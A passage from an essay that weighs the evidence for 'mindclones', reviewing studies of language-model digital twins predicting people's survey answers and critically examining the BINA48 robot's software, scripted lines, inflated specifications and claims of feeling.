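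Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's on the scale. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833. The twins scored 0.748 on average, and random answers scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 when given no information about the person, and 0.746 when given only fourteen demographic facts such as age, income and political party. Adding the person's hundreds of other answers raised the score by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

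The full record did help the twins rank people. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged 0.20 with the full record and 0.145 with demographics alone, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that has only their demographics might answer 3 for both. With the full record, it might answer 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each answer is still off by one point.

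The twins did not predict group averages especially well either. Their average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, making it roughly as reliable as the average of ten real people's answers. The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On questions of fact, they tended to answer correctly even when the people did not, although the record included people's results on cognitive tests. Mindware built on a language model would have the same problem, because it would have to suppress knowledge the person never had as well as knowledge she had forgotten.

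*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads one person's material and predicts that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The researchers excluded the answers to those questions from the material and dropped from the test any question that overlapped closely with the interview or with another survey question.

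With demographics alone, the model predicted 60.4 percent of the answers correctly, hardly better than the 59.3 percent it would have got by always choosing the most common answer. The interview raised this to 69.4 percent, and the interview and surveys together raised it to 72.8 percent. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answers only 79.5 percent of the time. The replicas that used both the interview and the surveys therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy from demographics alone and the participants' own consistency.

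Researchers often divide a replica's score by the person's own consistency in answering the same questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains this method and calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation". By this measure, Park and colleagues' best replicas score about 92 percent. But always giving the most common answer, which would not copy any particular person, scores about 75 percent.

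The replicas did worse at predicting how people would act in the games, where money was at stake. The interviews and surveys did not improve these predictions, which were no more accurate than guessing that everyone would behave like the average participant. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values turn into behaviour. If so, that is a problem for mindfiles, which contain a great deal of what people say about themselves.

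The two studies partly conflict on how much personal detail helps. Park and colleagues used a newer model, but Peng and colleagues also tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and performance remained modest. The choice of questions probably matters more than the model. Park and colleagues mostly asked about the kind of attitudes and circumstances people discuss in interviews and surveys, whereas Peng and colleagues tested many new situations. A mindclone that outlived its original by years would constantly face new situations.

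Rothblatt could point out that a five-year mindfile takes about 250 times as much effort as either group asked of its volunteers. But more of the same material seems to add little. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. Neither group, however, tested years of diaries and home video.

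### From answers to a person

Even a perfect score would show only that the answers matched. Park and colleagues' main replicas were all one program reading 1,052 different files. Rothblatt similarly compares mindware to a word processor and mindfiles to its documents, and she could say that each file produces a separate mind while the program is running it. But one good actor with 1,052 scripts could give the same answers without becoming any of the people, and a survey cannot distinguish between the two cases.

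Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, finds the present evidence narrow even with consciousness set aside. He distinguishes between resembling a particular person, seeming human, and being an individual with something to lose. Matching questionnaire answers tests one facet of resembling a particular person. He expects style, values and traits to be fairly easy to copy, but the way experience changes a person to be much harder. He also expects a spouse to notice failures that a stranger would miss, because a spouse knows how the person has developed over the years.

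Brunet thinks the best clone would diverge from the original "as the original would have diverged from itself". A mindfile is better suited to this than a two-hour interview, because five years of diary entries show how someone has changed. Terasem could test whether such a record is enough while its volunteers are still alive. It could set aside a copy of a volunteer's mindfile and wait five years. It could then build software from the old copy, give it an account of what had happened to her since, and ask her and her husband whether it had changed in the ways that she had.

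## Whether BINA48 is more than a chatbot

Terasem has already tried to rebuild one living person. In 2007 Martine Rothblatt asked David Hanson, founder of Hanson Robotics, to make a robot version of her wife, and journalists began meeting the result, BINA48, in 2010. The robot is only a head and shoulders. Amy Harmon, who interviewed it for the New York Times that year, described 30 motors under its rubbery skin that let it smile, frown and look puzzled (reprinted in Neatorama's *Interview with a Robot*, 2010). Kavner (2012) gave its price as $125,000 in *‘You, Robot’*.

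Bina's mindfile began as a set of video interviews. Kavner reports that Bruce Duncan, who runs the Terasem Movement Foundation and looks after the robot, recorded more than 20 hours with the two Rothblatts. Hanson Robotics, which made the robot, gives the figure as 100 hours in *Bina*. The higher figure is a sixth of the time Novoa's five-year programme would take, and the lower one is a thirtieth.

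### How the robot found an answer

Rothblatt's 2012 paper on the Terasem experiment described Terasem's mindware at the time as an existing chatbot program, Jabberwacky, that could also look things up in the person's mindfile. Jabberwacky works mainly by storing what people type to it and reusing a stored line when a similar remark comes up. Kavner describes BINA48 similarly, as a chatbot for small talk, an encyclopaedia for facts and a store of material from the interviews with Bina. But he doesn't name the chatbot, so it is not certain that Jabberwacky ran the robot.

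Roughly, when a visitor spoke, speech-recognition software turned the words into text, and the system's various parts searched for a match. The system selected one part's answer, and a synthetic voice read it out while motors moved the face. The journalist Jon Ronson interviewed the robot for GQ's *Robots Say the Damnedest Things* (2011) and played his recordings on Radiolab (2011). When he asked about the weather in London, the robot gave the temperature and reported light rain, which requires only a look-up.

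Such software could also explain some of the stranger replies. When Kavner asked for the farthest planet from the earth, BINA48 answered, "That which is the farthest planet from the earth." A program can produce that sentence by rearranging the question, without any information about planets. When Ronson asked on Radiolab whether the robot had a soul, part of its reply was "Doesn't everyone has a solar?" The speech recognition had probably transcribed "soul" as "solar", and the chatbot put the wrong word into a stock answer. Transcription errors this large were normal for Hanson's robots. At a conference in San Francisco, Ronson asked another of them, Zeno, "Is David Hanson God?" and a monitor showed that the software had transcribed the question as "If David uncertain dogs".

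### The most sentient robot in the world

Enthusiasts at that conference told Ronson that the "world's most sentient robot" was in Vermont, where Terasem kept BINA48. The publisher of *Virtually Human* later called BINA48 a nascent mindclone, and the art collective DIS, in its *Bina48*, describes a mindclone "like Bina48" as a "sentient digital replica" of a mind. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* describes a transhumanist event where the audience cheered after a judge declared the robot a juridical person with autonomy and awareness.

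Hanson Robotics's figures for BINA48 are the easiest of these claims to check, and as a description of the machine they are plainly false. The company credits it with a speed of 48 exaflops and 48 exabytes of memory. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2010 reached less than three thousandths of one, so BINA48 would have been more than 18,000 times faster. Kavner found it plugged into a desktop computer. The figures may have started as an aspiration to match the robot's name, which according to GQ includes 48 because Bina was that age when work began.

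When Ronson visited and said hello, the robot replied, "Well, uh, yeah, I know." It then talked about moving society forward, its dress and the short life of biological bodies. Duncan switched it off, adjusted the software and had Ronson read aloud so that it could learn his English accent. After that it greeted him properly, but Ronson found most of the next three hours "quite random and disappointing". The robot offered to sing and then refused. It said it would go to Vancouver if it had legs, and that the reason was "rather complicated".

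Near the end of the day, Ronson asked BINA48 where it had grown up. It said California, although its "robot incarnation" was from Plano, Texas, where Hanson had his laboratory. It then talked about looking after the whole family, and about a brother who had been a medic in Vietnam. It said he had done well for ten years after the war, then fallen apart, become homeless and called only to ask for money. Ronson's heart was pounding. Soon afterwards, the robot was repeating that it had a plan for a robot body and that Martine was its soul mate. When Ronson later described the conversation to Rothblatt, she said the story about the brother was all true.

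It was true of Bina. The robot also said, "I bring my mother out here sometimes", but BINA48 has no mother and travels in Duncan's suitcase. A mind that had absorbed Bina's memories and knew it was a robot would presumably have adjusted such a sentence, as happens in the line about Plano. The software seems to have played back something Bina had said in an interview. Kavner thought another lucid passage, in which BINA48 complained at length about Eli, one of the Rothblatts' sons, might also have come straight from Bina's interviews with Duncan.

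Ronson's follow-up questions did get fitting answers. When he asked in what way the brother had gone crazy, the robot told him. This is better than a random quotation, but Bina's interviewer may well have asked her much the same thing. If so, BINA48's software could have produced its most convincing answers with little work, by continuing to the next part of the recording.

When BINA48 named *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as its favourite book, Ronson suspected that a programmer had put the answer there. Duncan told him that the robot had several "parents", including staff at Hanson Robotics, and that Bina was its "higher key". In Duncan's view, the robot chose when to shift between these influences, and the choice showed its intelligence. But a program that searches several stores of text for the best match would also shift between them whenever a visitor's words matched a different store. Ronson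 told Radiolab that the robot "isn't conscious and has no sentience", even though he had briefly felt he was talking to a person.

### "I'm feeling lonely today"

Duncan had lunch with BINA48 every day, and he told Ronson that it sometimes said it was lonely. Mental Floss' *Humanoid Robot Thinks Taking Over The World Isn't Worth the Effort* summarises a later New York Times interview in which BINA48 said it felt lonely when people left it alone in the lab at night.

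If BINA48 really was lonely, something in the robot would have to change while nobody was there, and that change would have to cause the remark. We would expect more complaints after a weekend alone than after an hour. The robot would also have to be running while it was alone, but Ronson found it switched off when he arrived and watched Duncan switch it off again when he left. If the software merely retrieved a line, it needed only a stored sentence about loneliness and a question such as "How are you?" to match it with, and it could produce that sentence just as easily after a day of company. Terasem could investigate this by comparing the robot's complaints with the hours it had spent alone, and by recording which part of the software produced them.

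Ronson's interviews contain better evidence about BINA48's claim to feel confused. Before he met BINA48, he asked Zeno whether it enjoyed being a robot. Zeno couldn't say for sure, and added, "I am feeling a bit confused. Do you ever get that way?" On Radiolab, BINA48 says the same two sentences after the story about the brother. Zeno was a boy character with no connection to Bina, so the words can hardly have come from her mindfile. In *Humanoid Social Robotics*, the theatre director Thomas Riccio describes working on the "brain" of both robots as Hanson's lead narrative engineer between 2005 and 2011. Most likely the company gave both robots a shared stock of lines for moments when the software had nothing suitable to say, and the remark about confusion was one of them rather than a report of a feeling.

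Harmon asked BINA48 in 2010 what it was like to be a robot. *Sense, think and act* (Tobe, 2010) quotes the answer: "Well, I have never been anything else." Kavner got nearly the same reply two years later. Repetition alone doesn't rule out feelings, since many people repeat stock phrases for longer than that. But we have other grounds for thinking that people have feelings, while most of the evidence for BINA48's feelings was its sentences, which a writer could have supplied.

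The writers also scripted arguments, as in a sample Riccio prints of the character writing for Sophia, a later Hanson robot. In it, Sophia compares its database of responses to the way people pick up language, and ends, "I am a bit clunky now, but give me some time." BINA48 has made similar claims. In a conversation printed by Technology and Society, it told a visitor that artificial intelligence "lets me be alive" and would one day let it truly care. Such statements should not count as the machine's own testimony until we know who wrote them.

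### College and West Point

Hanson Robotics describes BINA48 as the first robot to enrol in and complete a college class, a 2017 philosophy course at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. Duncan said in the FUTURES Podcast episode *Robotic Mind Clones w/ Bruce Duncan* that the robot took part in a class on the philosophy of love with guidance from the instructor, William Barry. In 2018 Barry used the robot to help teach a class at the US Military Academy at West Point.

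Completing a course is weaker evidence of understanding for BINA48 than for a human student, because students usually can't pass without understanding something, while a machine with an encyclopaedia and a stock of opinions can contribute to a seminar without following it. Barry was also not an independent examiner, since he reportedly worked on the robot's software. In a fairer test, someone from outside the project would have marked the robot's answers mixed in with the other students' answers, without being told which were which. The students may still have benefited from arguing with the robot.

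### Speaking as a Black woman

The artist Stephanie Dinkins has filmed conversations with BINA48 since 2014. Document Journal's *In ‘Conversations with Bina48,’ the artist brushes with the future* (2023) reports that she came to the robot wondering how a Black woman had become the face of such advanced technology. In *Conversations with Bina48*, Dinkins asks whether an artist and a robot can build a relationship over time. By 2017, she was exploring whether it could speak from a Black woman's perspective at all, according to Gleisner's *Robots, Race, and Algorithms* (2017).

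When Dinkins raised this with Terasem, Duncan invited Bina back to record more about growing up as an African American in California and the racism she had faced. He told the FUTURES Podcast that the new material gave the robot "a little bit of that understanding". This was a decent response, but although BINA48 had Bina's face from the start, Terasem recorded more about her experience of race only after an outsider asked about it. Whoever chooses the interview questions for the mindfile decides which parts of a life the software can draw on, whereas Bina herself could have answered Dinkins's questions from memory.

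BINA48 has a Black woman's face and says "I", but its words sometimes come from Bina and sometimes from a writer or programmer at Hanson Robotics, as its favourite book apparently did. A visitor who wants to know what a Black woman thinks about something has no reliable way to tell whose opinion they are hearing.

### An 1890s automobile

Rothblatt told Ronson that the robot was like "an 1890s automobile", which runs on some days and splutters on others, and suggested that its point might be to encourage someone to do better. This is a fair reply to anyone who judges the whole program by one confused robot, but a weaker defence of the phrase "nascent mindclone". An early car did the same thing as later cars, only slowly and unreliably. To be an early mindclone, BINA48 would have to think as Bina does, if only for a few minutes at a time, but in its best minutes it seems to have been repeating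 Bina's own words. It was closer to a model of what its makers had in mind than to an early working version.

Duncan came close to accepting this on the FUTURES Podcast. "She's not a proof of anything", he said, only an illustration of the idea of uploading information about a mind and using it to approximate a person. He described the work as a multi-decade project still in its early stages. Describing BINA48 as an illustration answers the charge of failure, since an illustration isn't expected to work, but it also means accepting the charge of overstatement, since an illustration of a mindclone is not a mindclone.

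Both Duncan and Rothblatt went further than calling BINA48 an early prototype. Duncan also said on the podcast that the robot was becoming an extension of Bina with "a mind of her own". When Ronson mentioned to Rothblatt that BINA48 complained of loneliness, she looked upset and told him that she had asked Duncan to spend more time with it and had insisted on a nice room for it. Ronson came away certain that she believed it had real feelings. I see no reason to doubt her sincerity, but her belief and Duncan's remark mean that the early-prototype defence was not simply a correction of other people's publicity.

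The project's aim has also shifted. Duncan told the podcast that an exact copy was probably not practical, and that friends and teachers were now shaping the robot, including the poet Sasha Stiles. He compared this to children coming home from school with ideas their parents never gave them. These additions may make BINA48 more interesting to talk to, but each one makes it a poorer test of whether a mindfile can rebuild a person. The robot also does not share a life with its original, as Rothblatt expects mindclones to do. When Kavner visited, Bina had spoken to it only a few times, and Duncan says that she regards it as something like a "country cousin", which implies a separate person.

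Duncan's other comparison, to a portrait, suits the robot much better. New York magazine, as quoted by Mental Floss, explained that BINA48 mimics Bina's verbal tics so that if she dies, Martine and the children "will always have Bina48". A good talking portrait might comfort them a great deal without being conscious.

### With a language model inside

Terasem has since changed the software. Talking Galleries' *Bina48*, a biography of the robot from 2024 or later, lists "large language model integration" alongside customised algorithms and facial recognition. It does not name the model or explain how the model uses Bina's mindfile.

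A current language model would fix most of what exasperated Ronson. BINA48 would respond to the question asked, keep track of what he had said a minute earlier and not get stuck repeating itself. Better speech recognition would probably have caught the word "soul". Calling BINA48 a fraud because it babbles is a criticism of software from 2010. These upgrades would not make it any clearer whether BINA48 feels anything, because fluent talk about feelings is weak evidence of having them.

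The upgrade makes it harder to tell how much of Bina is in the robot. Duncan told the FUTURES Podcast that Terasem wanted a high-fidelity response rather than "the generic response", but language models are very good at producing generic responses. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were hardly more accurate with a person's full record than with a few demographic facts. Terasem could check for the same problem by running two versions of BINA48, one with the mindfile and one with only a short description of Bina. Her family, without being told which was which, would then pick the one that answered more as she would.

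With the old robot, Ronson noticed when a programmer's taste in books replaced Bina's and when the story of her brother began and ended. A language model can hide these transitions. If he asked about the brother now, the robot might tell the story in new words and answer every follow-up question, including some that nobody ever asked Bina. It would have to make up those answers, and Ronson would have no way of knowing which they were.
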